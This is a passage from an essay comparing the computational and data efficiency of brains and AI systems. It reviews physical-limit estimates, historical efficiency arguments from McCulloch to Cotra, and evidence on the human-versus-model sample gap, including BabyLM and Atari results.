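2. A synapse does something closer to multiplying two numbers than to flipping a bit. Cannell calculated that doing this to a precision of eight bits takes about 100,000 charged particles and 10^−15 joules.
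3. Signals have to travel. The brain contains about a million kilometers of wiring, and he estimated that sending signals through it takes at least 0.1 to 1 watt.

At 10^14 to 10^15 operations per second, the synapses would need another 0.1 to 1 watt. This brings the total to at most about 2 watts, so a 20-watt brain might be only ten to a hundred times less efficient than the best conventional machine of its kind. If this estimate is right, engineers who match the brain's energy efficiency will have made most of the available gains.

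Several people dispute the claim that the brain is close to the physical limits of efficiency. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* replies directly to Cannell. Byrnes points out that a nerve fiber carrying a signal spends energy along its whole length, even though it only moves a bit from one place to another. Landauer's limit sets no minimum for that job because the fiber erases nothing. David Wolpert expected a neuron sending one bit to be very far from the theoretical limits (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert*, 2020). The physicist Jess Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near Landauer's limit (Open Philanthropy, *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel*, 2020).

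Part of the disagreement is about which computers the limits apply to. A participant in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, a 2023 contest to find errors in Cannell's argument, noted that his limits covered only conventional computers. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing bits, could in principle be more efficient, but nobody knows how to build a practical one that could run AI.

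Even if Cannell is right about the physics, an engineered system can use more power and space than a brain. A commenter on the *$250 prize* page thought the dispute hardly mattered, because a machine could draw 1,000 times a brain's power and still be cheap to run. More power can also make a system faster. By Cannell's figures, brain-like hardware running a thousand times faster than a brain would draw about 10 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, it could do a year's thinking in under nine hours for about $9 of electricity. Nobody has built such hardware at the scale of a brain, and Cannell doesn't think ordinary graphics cards could run a brain-sized network that fast, because they lose too much time and energy moving data from memory.

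His argument also leaves plenty of room for better methods, because it concerns the energy used per operation, not the number of operations that learning takes. Cannell estimated that if people understood what is still unknown about the brain, about 1,000 graphics cards could train a brain-sized model in about a month for $1 million. At 10^14 operations per second each, the cards would do about 2.6×10^23 operations, nearly 400 times fewer than a recent training run. He disagrees with Byrnes about how many cards it would take, mainly because of memory, but both think present training methods waste most of the computation they use.

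### Does learning from less data take more computation?

Some critics of Byrnes argue that a learner can usually learn from less data only by doing more computation on each piece of it. They therefore think the brain's sample efficiency is not evidence of a method that needs less computation, and that an AI system that learned as people do might need more computation than today's models.

There is good evidence that AI can use more computation to learn from less data. According to the scaling law, a model with 100 times as many parameters can reach the same loss with about a fifth of the data, but its training takes 19 times as many operations. Game-playing programs can also use extra computation to reduce the data they need. EfficientZero V2 scored above the human average across a set of Atari games after about two hours of play. It learned a simulator of the game, called a world model,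 and used it to examine many simulated moves for each real one. The brain may do something similar when it replays memories or plans ahead.

Developers can sometimes use less data without using more computation. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on that much new text. Both take the same number of operations, so repeating text can cut the data needed by up to three quarters with almost no loss in performance. A fourfold saving is small next to a 50,000-fold gap, but it shows that ordinary training uses more data than it needs for the same amount of computation.

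Byrnes mainly answers that he never used sample efficiency to estimate the computation needed. He also doubts that imagined practice explains much about how people learn. Someone playing chess in their head isn't paying attention to the world, so the imagined game replaces other experience and adds little to the total. A program that plays 100 real games and 40 million imagined ones has still learned from 40 million games, and he thinks this is the number to compare with a person's.

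Byrnes gives learning to drive as an example of something that no amount of extra computation can yet achieve. A teenager can drive after 18 years of ordinary experience and 30 hours of practice. He argues that no known general learning program could do so after the same practice and the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books. If one could, he says, companies would have used it, because that would have been much easier than what they did to build self-driving cars. His critics reply that a much larger version of existing programs might manage it, but would be too big for a car's computer. Nobody has tested a program of that size in this way.

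The lifetime calculation helps to resolve part of this dispute, because it includes any computation a brain uses to replay memories or imagine the future. At Carlsmith's central estimate, the lifetime total is 10^24 operations, a hundredth of what a frontier training run uses, so extra computation can't explain why people need far less text. If the brain performs 10^17 operations per second, a lifetime and a training run use equal amounts of computation, and much of the difference in data could come from using that computation differently. How much room there is for improvement therefore depends heavily on what a synapse does, which neuroscientists haven't settled.

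The critics could add that evolution did much of the computation in advance. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which can hold at most 750 megabytes, and only part of that concerns the brain. The genome's size limits how much knowledge evolution could have passed on, but not how much searching it took to find such a good design. If the search took most of the computation, AI researchers would have to find a shortcut or run a large search of their own, but they would need to do it only once because every system they trained afterward could use the result.

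## How earlier arguments from efficiency turned out

People have compared the efficiency of brains and computers since the 1940s, so we can check how well their conclusions have lasted. Some argued that machines would never be able to do certain things. Others only described the difference in efficiency, or used it to estimate when AI would arrive.

### Vacuum tubes and Niagara Falls

The saying that an electronic brain would need Niagara Falls to power it is usually, and correctly, credited to Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist who helped found the mathematical study of neural networks. In *The brain computing machine*, McCulloch (1949) described the brain to electrical engineers as a computer whose relays are its ten billion nerve cells. ENIAC, an early electronic computer with some 10,000 tubes, had no more relays than a flatworm has nerve cells. McCulloch wrote that a vacuum-tube computer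 with as many relays as the brain would not fit in a large building, and would need Niagara Falls to power it and the Niagara River to cool it.

Time magazine reported another version of the saying from a talk by McCulloch, in which it takes only 10 million tubes to use up Niagara. Neither version fits the figures that the mathematician John von Neumann used a few years later. He put the power of one tube at 5 to 10 watts, so 10 million tubes would draw 50 to 100 megawatts, which is 1 to 2 percent of the around 5 gigawatts that the power plants at Niagara can generate today. The 10 billion tubes in McCulloch's own version would draw 50 to 100 gigawatts, or 10 to 20 times what the plants can generate.

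McCulloch also estimated the brain's power from how much it warms the blood. He got a quarter of a kilocalorie per minute, which he gave as 2.4 watts. The correct conversion is about 17 watts, close to the modern figure.

He left open the possibility that machines could match the brain, but wrote that engineers could not hope to compete with nature until they could print the parts of a tube on plastic, with films one molecule thick between them. Chipmakers have since done something similar by printing transistors on silicon. The RTX 4090 gaming card draws 450 watts and has about 76 billion transistors, over seven times as many as McCulloch's ten billion relays, though a transistor does much less than a nerve cell. The Niagara comparison depended on how much power a tube uses, and by the early 1960s engineers were building new computers with transistors instead.

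Von Neumann made a more careful comparison in a set of unfinished lectures, published in 1958 after his death:

| Component | Power (watts) | Reaction time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 10^−9 | 10^−4 to 10^−2 |
| Vacuum tube | 5 to 10 | 10^−7 to 10^−6 |
| Transistor of the 1950s | 0.1 | 10^−7 to 10^−6 |

He concluded that neurons were ahead by a factor of 10^8 to 10^9 in size and energy, and that artificial parts were ahead by 10^4 to 10^5 in speed. For the same energy, neurons could therefore perform about 10,000 times as many actions in a given time. He warned against relying on that number alone, because some steps in a calculation have to wait for the results of others, and many slow parts can't always replace one fast part.

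Von Neumann used these figures to explain how brains and computers were designed, and did not infer a limit from them. He expected efficient brains to do many things at once with slow parts, and efficient computers to do things one after another with fast parts. This described computers well for decades, but it no longer fits AI chips, which do thousands of operations at once because transistors have become so small and cheap. The RTX 4090 uses about 6×10^−9 watts per transistor, six times von Neumann's figure for a neuron. In about seventy years, engineers closed nearly all of a 10^8-fold gap in power per component.

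### Dreyfus on insight and counting

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) argued for a limit to what AI can do, partly by comparing how many possibilities people and programs consider when they solve a problem. Chess programs worked through possible moves one by one, which he called "counting out". People seemed to consider far fewer than 100 positions before they moved. He quoted a player who noticed that a rook was undefended and only then began counting out. Dreyfus argued that the player had "zeroed in" on the rook without checking each piece, guided by a vague awareness of the whole board.

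He thought a program could not play well without that awareness. If it examined every line of play, the number of positions would grow exponentially, and if it used rules of thumb to skip some lines, it would sometimes skip the winning one. Everyday problems were worse, because nobody can list everything that might matter. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, jockey and past performance, but the result might depend on whether the jockey has just had a fight with the owner. A program that checked every such possibility would never finish.

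Dreyfus divided intelligent activity into four areas, and thought digital computers could master only two of them:

| Area | Examples | What Dreyfus expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rote association | Memory games, word-by-word translation | Success | Success |
| Simple formal problems | Tic-tac-toe, checkers | Success | Success |
| Complex formal problems | Chess, go, difficult proofs | Limited progress | Programs beat top players at chess in 1997 and at go in 2016 |
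| Open-ended problems | Riddles, translation that depends on context | No success | Language models translate and converse fluently |

He thought significant progress in the last two areas would need an entirely different sort of computer, and that the brain was the only existing example. He also anticipated the argument that Stiefel and Coggan made almost sixty years later, writing that a digital computer could in principle simulate the brain's physics, but that solving the equations for even the simplest reaction would take prohibitively long.

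Dreyfus was right about the next few years. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Dreyfus also reported that no program could play even amateur chess. That was fair in 1965, but two years later he lost to a program called Mac Hack.

Dreyfus was wrong, in the long run, to assume that digital computers could use only information that someone had made explicit and unambiguous. A neural network runs on a digital computer, but nobody has to list the features it should look for. The go program AlphaGo used one network to pick out promising moves before it searched any of them, which is much like zeroing in. Dreyfus may have described skilled players correctly, but he mistook a weakness of the programs of his day for a weakness of the machines they ran on.

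He was more cautious about timing. He wrote that only experiments could show how far faster machines and cleverer methods would get, although he thought the slowdown he saw suggested that "the boundary may be near."

### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, made a similar argument to British science funders in his survey of AI, the main part of the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). He found that most researchers were disappointed with the previous 25 years and singled out one general cause, the combinatorial explosion. As a program's knowledge grows, the number of ways to combine its pieces grows far faster. In theorem proving, he wrote, this quickly cancelled out any advantage from better computers.

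An argument for a ceiling requires that the computation needed rise steeply with the level of performance, as it does in chess. If a player has 30 legal moves in each position, looking ten moves ahead means considering 30^10 sequences, or about 590 trillion. A computer a thousand times faster can look only two moves further, because two more moves multiply the number of sequences by 900.

Lighthill thought programs avoided the combinatorial explosion only when people gave them a lot of detailed knowledge about the problem. Chess programs had reached the level of an experienced amateur, but they judged positions with a formula that people had written from their own experience. He therefore credited people with the intelligence and the machine only with speed. He also suspected that no software could simulate the brain's ability to organize itself, because the brain uses specialized hardware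 to do important tasks very efficiently.

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name, replied that researchers had known about the explosion from the beginning. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, he pointed out that "heuristic" usually means a device for reducing it. If a heuristic cuts the moves worth considering from 30 to 5, looking ten moves ahead means examining about 10 million sequences, 60 million times fewer than without the heuristic. The number still grows exponentially, but a thousandfold faster computer can look four moves further instead of two. McCarthy added that chess programs went wrong mainly because they failed to examine the right line of play, and less often because they misjudged a position.

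Lighthill limited his forecast to the next 25 years and considered anything later too uncertain to discuss. He was right about the most important point. He reported that people who had studied the work generally thought it unrealistic to expect that general systems able to learn and handle a large body of knowledge would appear in the twentieth century, and none did. He was wrong about some narrower tasks. Recognizing handwritten characters seemed to him "completely out of reach", but by the late 1990s banks were using neural networks to read handwritten checks.

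McCarthy was too optimistic about the same period. He had a £250 bet that depended on chess programs getting much better by 1978, and he lost it when the chess master David Levy beat the strongest program of the time.

The combinatorial explosion is real, and faster computers have not abolished it. But the assumption that people would always have to supply the knowledge to control it was wrong. Modern systems learn from examples or practice which possibilities they can ignore. The *Lighthill Report*'s forecast of slow progress helped slow this work in Britain, because it led universities and funders to lose confidence in AI for almost a decade.

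### Gold's theorem

Arguments from data have a similar history, though people often overstate what the best-known mathematical result shows. In 1967 the computer scientist E. Mark Gold asked when a learner could work out a language from examples alone. He treated a language as a set of strings of symbols. A "text" for a language is an endless sequence of its strings in which each one appears at least once. After each string, the learner guesses a grammar. It identifies the language "in the limit" if, for every possible text, it eventually guesses a correct grammar and never changes it.

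Gold proved that no learner can do this for every language in a class that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite language. His proof constructs a misleading text for any learner that can identify all the finite languages. The text is built from the strings of the infinite language, labelled s1, s2, s3 and so on.

1. Show it s1 repeatedly until it guesses the language that contains only s1. It must do so eventually, because s1 repeated forever is a text for that language.
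2. Show it s2 repeatedly until it guesses the language that contains only s1 and s2.
3. Continue in the same way with s3, s4 and every later string.

Every string of the infinite language eventually appears, so the whole sequence is a text for that language. But the learner never settles on a guess, so it fails to identify the language.

The theorem covers many standard classes of formal grammar, including the context-free grammars that linguists and programmers often use. It applies to every possible learner, so if its conditions held for human languages, a child couldn't learn one from examples any more than a machine could by reading. Since children do learn languages, at least one of the conditions must not hold for them. Gold suggested that human languages might form a smaller class, that children might receive corrections in some unrecognized way, or that the order and choice of sentences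 they hear might be restricted.

The theorem also isn't about sample efficiency, because the learner sees an endless text and has unlimited time. The result depends heavily on the misleading text. In 1969 James Horning showed that a learner can identify probabilistic context-free grammars from examples alone, with probability 1, if the sentences appear at random with the frequencies the grammar assigns them. A language model's task is easier still, because it only has to predict text well, not find an exactly correct grammar.

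### The poverty of the stimulus

The linguist Noam Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus is about the evidence that children actually get. To turn "The man who is tall is happy" into a question, English speakers move the second "is" to the front. A simpler rule, "move the first 'is'", works for most of the questions a young child hears, but here it would produce "Is the man who tall is happy?" Children rarely make that mistake. Chomsky inferred that they are born with knowledge that rules out grammars with such rules, which in the terms used here is a strong prior.

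This claim is about how children learn, and it doesn't imply a limit on what machines can do. If it is right, engineers could build a similar prior into a machine or make up for the lack of one with more data.

In 2023 Chomsky, the linguist Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull went further in a *New York Times* essay, "The False Promise of ChatGPT". They contrasted the mind, which works with small amounts of information, with a chatbot that needs enormous amounts. They argued that language models differ so much from people that they have defects nobody can remove. Such models can describe and predict but can't explain, they wrote, and they learn languages that are impossible for humans as easily as real ones. They gave the example "John is too stubborn to talk to", which means that nobody can talk to John. A program that relied on analogies with other sentences might take it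 to mean that John won't talk to anyone.

Evidence has gone against these claims about machines. Current chatbots interpret the sentence correctly. In 2024, Julie Kallini and colleagues tested the claim about impossible languages by training small language models on English and on artificial versions of it, some with scrambled word order and others with rules that depended on counting words. The models learned ordinary English more easily. Larger models have also had success with open mathematical problems, which would be hard to explain if they had no grasp of why anything is true.

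The claim about children has held up better. A model that learns grammar from trillions of words shows that a learner doesn't need an innate grammar if it has vastly more data than a child. To find out whether a child's amount of data would also be enough, researchers have to train models on similarly small collections of text.

### Using the brain to date AI

Ajeya Cotra used the brain's computation to forecast AI, without arguing for a limit. In a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, she estimated how much computation training transformative AI would take, using several reference points she called biological anchors. The lowest was the brain's lifetime total of about 10^24 operations. The highest was everything animals' nervous systems computed over evolution, about 10^41 operations. Most of her other anchors assumed a neural network that does about as much computation per second as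 a brain, and differed in how much experience it would need.

She gave only 5 percent weight to the lifetime anchor and 10 percent to the evolution anchor. She then combined the anchors with forecasts of computing prices, spending and algorithmic progress, and arrived at a median date of around 2050.

The highest anchor is 10^17 times the lowest, but the dates they imply differ much less. Going from the lowest to the highest would take about 28 years if the computation used in training grew 4-fold a year, and about 56 years if it doubled each year. This is why Cotra could get a usable forecast from such uncertain estimates, and why the forecast depended so heavily on how fast she expected computation to grow.

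Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in a 2021 essay, "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works". He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that we can infer little about how much one needs from how much the other uses. He pointed out that a brain also uses 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He cited earlier forecasts of the same kind, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 estimate that supercomputers would match people by about 2010. Yudkowsky acknowledged that his own behavior suggested a median arrival date well before 2050, and he did not think AI was further away than Cotra did.

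In 2022, Cotra moved her median for transformative AI to about 2040 and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from roughly 15 to 35 percent. Her reasons included several cases of surprisingly fast progress and a lower bar for what would count as transformative. In a 2023 discussion, she put the median time until AI could do 99 percent of fully remote jobs, a somewhat different milestone, at about 13 years, or around 2036.

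AI developers have since passed the lifetime anchor, but AI is not yet transformative. This supports Yudkowsky's objection, because matching a lifetime of brain computation was not enough by itself. However, recent training runs use around 10^26 operations, which is still near the bottom of Cotra's range, and the resulting systems already do original mathematics. If her method was flawed, she probably overestimated how far away powerful AI was.

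### What the record supports

The arguments that failed worst generalized from one method to all machines. Dreyfus was right that the programs of 1965 could not pick out what mattered, and the general theorem provers of Lighthill's time did fail because of the combinatorial explosion that worried him. Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull were right that chatbots need far more text than children do. Each comparison was roughly accurate, but it didn't show what another method, or the same method with more resources, could do.

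McCulloch's conclusion has held up better because it was conditional. He named the technology engineers would need to compete with the brain, and they eventually built something like it. Patel and Sutskever also make conditional claims when they argue that present methods need a new way of learning, so the failure of Dreyfus's prediction is weak evidence against them. It is stronger evidence against inferring from the efficiency gap that no future AI could do a particular task.

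The record also probably makes arguments for limits look worse than they are, because a machine that does something experts called impossible is news, while hardly anyone notices when a limit holds. For example, nobody has solved chess by working through every possible game, and nobody expects to, because there are far too many. Suppose people remember every limit that a machine has broken, but only one in five of those that held. If they recall six broken limits and one that held, the true record is six broken and about five that held.

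Optimists also made predictions that failed, including Simon's forecast and McCarthy's bet. Lighthill mentioned letters from respected scientists who thought that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. Skeptics who pointed to how much computation search requires predicted those decades better than the optimists did. On this record, a large efficiency gap is a fair reason to expect delay while the method stays the same, but it doesn't reliably show how long that will be.

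## How large the sample gap is when like is compared with like

The size of the data gap also affects what it can show about limits. The ratio runs from several hundred thousand to less than one, depending on what counts as data and which kinds of learning one compares.

### Counting only words

The gap is largest when only words are counted. A child has heard about 50 million words by age five, according to research cited in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026). BabyLM, an annual contest to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, allows 100 million words, a round figure for a 13-year-old. Patel estimates 200 million for an adult, and the highest estimate given earlier was 350 million by college age.

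For comparison, Meta trained Llama 4 Scout, a model anyone can download, on about 40 trillion tokens, or some 31 trillion words at about 1.3 tokens per word. The token figure comes from a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong whose main claim is that most of the sample gap disappears in fair comparisons.

| Person | Words so far | Words in the model's training text for each of the person's |
|---|---|---|
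| Five-year-old | 50 million | 600,000 |
| 13-year-old | 100 million | 300,000 |
| Adult (Patel) | 200 million | 150,000 |
| College-age adult (highest estimate) | 350 million | 90,000 |

These ratios overstate the gap, because the person and the model don't reach the same level of performance. The model can write in many languages and answer questions about law and medicine, which no five-year-old can do.

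### Adding the senses

Children also see, hear, touch and move. In 2024 the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated how much data reaches a child through the eyes. He assumed two million optic nerve fibers, each carrying 10 bytes a second, and 16,000 waking hours by the age of four. That makes 1,150 terabytes, about 57 times the 20 terabytes it takes to store 10 trillion tokens of text. By age 12, the same assumptions give about 170 times as much data as the text.

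The LessWrong essay corrects several of these numbers. Researchers who recorded signals from guinea-pig retinas estimated in 2006 that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second through a million fibers. That is 10 bits a second per fiber, an eighth of LeCun's figure. Both eyes see mostly the same scene, so the essay counts the pair as 1.2 eyes. Over about 200 million waking seconds, a 12-year-old's eyes have sent the brain

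1.2 × 10^6 fibers × 10 bits per second × 2 × 10^8 seconds = 2.4 × 10^15 bits

or about 300 terabytes. Text takes 16 bits per token to store, but much of it is predictable, and the essay puts the actual information at about 4 bits per token. The 40 trillion tokens then hold 1.6 × 10^14 bits, so the child has received about 15 times as much through the eyes alone.

| Visual data by age 12 | Text | Visual data as a multiple of text |
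|---|---|---|
| LeCun's estimate | 10 trillion tokens, as stored | 170 |
| LeCun's estimate | 40 trillion tokens, as stored | 43 |
| Measured retinal output | 40 trillion tokens, information only | 15 |
| Measured retinal output | 40 trillion tokens, as stored | 4 |

The 15-fold figure favors the idea that children get more data, because it removes most of the repetition from the text but not from the visual data. A child may spend hours looking at the same bedroom, and the retina keeps sending signals the whole time.

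Patel's estimate in *The data black hole at the center of AI* is far lower, at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens for everything a person senses by adulthood. Spread over the waking hours of childhood, 100 billion tokens is about 260 a second, whereas the retinal estimate is 3 million a second at 4 bits per token. Patel doesn't explain how he got his figure, but a low number makes sense if one counts only what is worth remembering about a scene. Nobody knows how much of the retina's output a child learns from, so the sensory total could be 15 times larger than a frontier text collection or hundreds of times smaller.

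Byrnes, commenting on the essay, adds that anyone who counts a child's vision should also count the images that frontier models train on. He doesn't know how much data that is, but guesses it is a lot.

### What blind and deafblind people show

A child may receive far more data than it needs. Patel points out that blind or deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, and infers that billions of sensory tokens are not what makes people smart. Byrnes says the same of people who are both blind and deaf, except at tasks that directly involve the missing senses. Neither cites a study, but there are well-known examples, such as Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at 19 months and later graduated from college and wrote several books.

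Byrnes believes that vision supplies over 99 percent of the brain's sensory data, and vision and hearing together over 99.5 percent. If so, a child blind from birth gets at most 2.4 × 10^13 bits by age 12, about a seventh of the information in the 40 trillion tokens. A deafblind child gets at most half of that. A sighted child receives 15 times more data than a frontier model, but these children receive less than the model and still learn to reason. This is good evidence against the idea that people learn quickly because their eyes supply so much data.

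Data other than words may still matter. Even the deafblind child's 1.2 × 10^13 bits would be over 20,000 times the information in 100 million words. Touch and movement may also teach more per bit than reading does, because a child can push an object and immediately feel what happens. The percentages are uncertain. Byrnes was quoting them from memory, and the guess in the LessWrong essay is that the other senses together might double the visual total. If so, a blind child would still receive about 15 times as much data as the text contains.

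Patel also argues that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words. He gives no count, and a deaf child in a signing family may see about as much language as a hearing child hears.

### What evolution could have supplied

A child is also born with whatever evolution has built into the brain, which some people compare to pretraining.

The genome's 750 megabytes are far too small to hold a trained network. (Patel says 3 gigabytes, but a base pair takes two bits, not a whole byte.) A model with 5 trillion parameters takes up about 5 terabytes at one byte per parameter, nearly 7,000 times as much. Recording a single bit for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses would take 12.5 terabytes. So evolution can't have passed on the results of learning as a stored trained network.

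But a small amount of prior knowledge can save a huge amount of data. Suppose a learner has to discover a hidden rule that sorts items into two groups by 20 yes-or-no features. If it assumes nothing, it must see all of the million or so possible items, because any item it hasn't seen could belong to either group. If it knows from the start that the rule depends on one feature, six well-chosen items are enough. That knowledge fits in one sentence. The size of the genome therefore limits how many facts a baby could be born with, but not how much data the baby's built-in assumptions could save.

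Lee and colleagues (2026), whose experiment the LessWrong essay describes, found that something similar works for language models. They first trained a model on 160 million tokens of artificial grid patterns. Each pattern followed a different hidden rule, which the model had to infer to predict what came next. The model then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as one that started from scratch. It even did better than a model first trained on 1.6 billion tokens of web text. So practice at finding rules can help a model learn language, even when the practice contains no words. But the gain was far smaller than the gap in words.

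Evolution could have supplied such assumptions through the brain's layout, its learning rules, and the drives that direct it toward some experiences over others. According to the essay, the brain's learning rule is probably not much better than backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust a network's parameters. Rules that neuroscientists have proposed as more realistic generally do worse on large AI tasks. This is weak evidence, because nobody knows which rule the brain uses, and the proposed rules may lack what makes it good.

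AI experiments give more direct support for drives. Ordinary reinforcement learning fails at some video games in which a player gets no points until it has explored for a long time. Agent57, a DeepMind program with an extra reward for finding anything new, beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a common test set, although it practiced far longer than a person would. Specifying curiosity might take very little of the genome. Hunger, pain and social feelings are more finely tuned to human life, and engineers might need a lot of computation to find useful equivalents.

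### People without their prior knowledge

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much of people's speed comes from what they already know. They built a game in which a character climbs ladders, avoids spikes and monsters, picks up a key and reaches a door. Players got no instructions. The researchers then made versions that hid or changed familiar cues and recruited 120 new players for each.

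| Version | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original game | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that needed an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space that looked like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for monsters | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Every platform and ladder drawn differently | 7.6 | 14.8 |
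| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All visual clues about objects hidden | 20 | 40 |

With all the clues hidden, people explored almost at random, and many reported that they could finish only by memorizing the game. The 20-minute average may be too low, because many players gave up and the study allowed at most 30 minutes. The researchers had to more than double the pay to keep people playing.

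Dubey and colleagues also compared people with a reinforcement learning program on a smaller game, because the full one was too hard for any program they had. People needed about 3,000 key presses with the normal pictures and 6,500 when the pictures had no meaning. The program needed about 4 million either way, so removing the meaning cut the gap from about 1,300-fold to 600-fold. If hiding everything had slowed people elevenfold, as it did in the larger game, the gap would have been about 120-fold.

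Even then, the players would have kept some advantages, such as knowing that things fall and that the left arrow key moves a character left. The researchers themselves struggled to finish the game when they also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, despite having played an earlier version hundreds of times. However, the program's results include only successful runs, so its true average was probably worse.

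This experiment is the best evidence that prior knowledge explains much of the gap in games. It doesn't show where that knowledge came from, and a person had to learn most of it from earlier experience. A commenter on the LessWrong essay cites research in which a program with built-in concepts of objects, physics and goals learned similar games nearly as quickly as people do. That suggests known learning methods can be efficient when someone supplies the right assumptions.

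Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. In another game by Dubey and colleagues, human players saw a princess, assumed she was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random found hidden rewards on the way and scored almost four times as much.

### Two hours of Atari

Newer programs learn many games from about as much play as a person gets. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced EfficientZero, which beat the human score on 14 of 26 Atari games after two hours of practice on each. DQN (2015) had used 500 times more data. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) raised the count to 15 games. The human scores come from a tester who had practiced each game for about two hours, so the comparison is fairly even in playing time. However, the program's two hours don't include its additional training in a learned simulator.

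The average hides how much the results vary from game to game:

| Game | Human score | EfficientZero V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 8,503 | 61,810 |
| Breakout | 30.5 | 400 |
| Alien | 7,128 | 1,558 |
| Seaquest | 42,055 | 1,974 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 100 |
| Freeway | 29.6 | 0 |

On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1, the program's mean score is 2.43 but its median is only 1.29, because a few very high scores raise the mean. It does well mainly at games that reward fast reactions and give points often. Its worst failures are in games that require patience, exploration or a long plan before any reward. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road, and the program never got it across. A person can see what to do from the picture, but the program has to get the chicken across by luck before it can learn that crossing earns a point.

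So the gap is smaller than one in some of these games and too large to measure in others. The failures could also be remedied by means other than more data. Dreamer 4, a 2025 system that the LessWrong essay describes, learned to mine diamonds in Minecraft without playing the game. It practiced inside a world model built from 2,500 hours of recordings, about a hundredth of the data used in earlier attempts. In a related test, it learned most of what it needed to know about the effects of actions when only 100 of those hours included a record of the player's controls. Language models have also finished the long adventure game Pokémon Red, helped by what they had already read about the world. In that case, both the person and the machine start with prior knowledge.

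### Language models on a child's ration of words

The BabyLM contest tests whether a model can learn language from as few words as a child. Entrants train on at most 10 million or 100 million words. The 2025 round also capped the total number of words used in training, counting repeats, at 100 million or 1 billion respectively (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*).

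The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. A model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 0.5. Among the models that Bazin and colleagues review, the best scored 0.81 after training on 10 million words and 0.86 after training on 100 million. An individual person scores nearly 0.9, and the majority verdict of several people scores 0.96. Some BabyLM models do about as well on this test as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which trained on vastly more text. For ordinary grammar, the gap is small. Children process grammar much as adults do by the age of five, after about 50 million words. A model gets close with 100 million words, which is twice as many, or 20 times as many if each of its ten readings of the text is counted.

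Rarer constructions are much harder for language models. A small GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 0.65 on PoSH-Bench, which tests the sentence types that linguists cite when they argue for innate grammar. The models did hardly better than chance on forming questions, Chomsky's example in the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, and they did no better when trained on 50 million words than on 10 million. Bazin and colleagues conclude that results from these models have neither refuted nor confirmed Chomsky's argument.

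They also found that the kind of text made no consistent difference. Models trained on Wikipedia scored about as well as models trained on transcripts of speech to children. A transcript leaves out the pointing, the shared attention and the objects in the room, so a child may get much of the benefit of that speech from things the model never receives.

Charpentier and colleagues also report that the models scored below people on a set of language-understanding tests and didn't learn reliably from examples in a prompt. Earlier research found that the internal mechanism for this in-context learning appears only after 2.5 billion to 5 billion tokens of training, about 10 to 20 times as many words as an adult has encountered.

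Progress at this scale has been slow. In 2025 no entry in the 100-million-word contest beat the previous year's winning method. In *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026) trained on 10 million words and passed each one through the same layers up to 16 times, which raised the average score on three tests slightly, from 45.1 to 46.2. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) announced in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that the contest's 2026 round adds Dutch and Chinese, which will show whether the pattern is specific to English.

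### Learning one more skill

The most important comparison for Patel's case is between how much data a trained model and a person each need to learn a further skill. His examples are robots and the experts that companies hire to teach models such skills. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while AI systems still can't do complex, open-ended work with robots after millions of hours of recorded demonstrations. The ratio of hours is over 100,000, but it again compares unequal learners, because the person has used their own hands for decades and most of a language model's training has nothing to do with hands.

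Facts are easier to count than skills. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight small models on Wikipedia and counted how many sentences mentioned both halves of a fact, such as an aircraft and its manufacturer. They then gave the models multiple-choice questions and fitted the chance of a correct answer after x such sentences:

P(correct) = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α

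A model with a larger α learns from fewer mentions. The best model, with 360 million parameters, had an α of 0.120, and the worst had 0.084. By this formula, the best model needs about 110 mentions to have an even chance of answering correctly, and the worst needs about 840. A person can often remember such a fact after reading it a few times. But these models are thousands of times smaller than frontier models, and larger models did better on rare facts. The count of mentions is also rough, because a sentence can name an aircraft and a company without identifying the company as the aircraft's maker.

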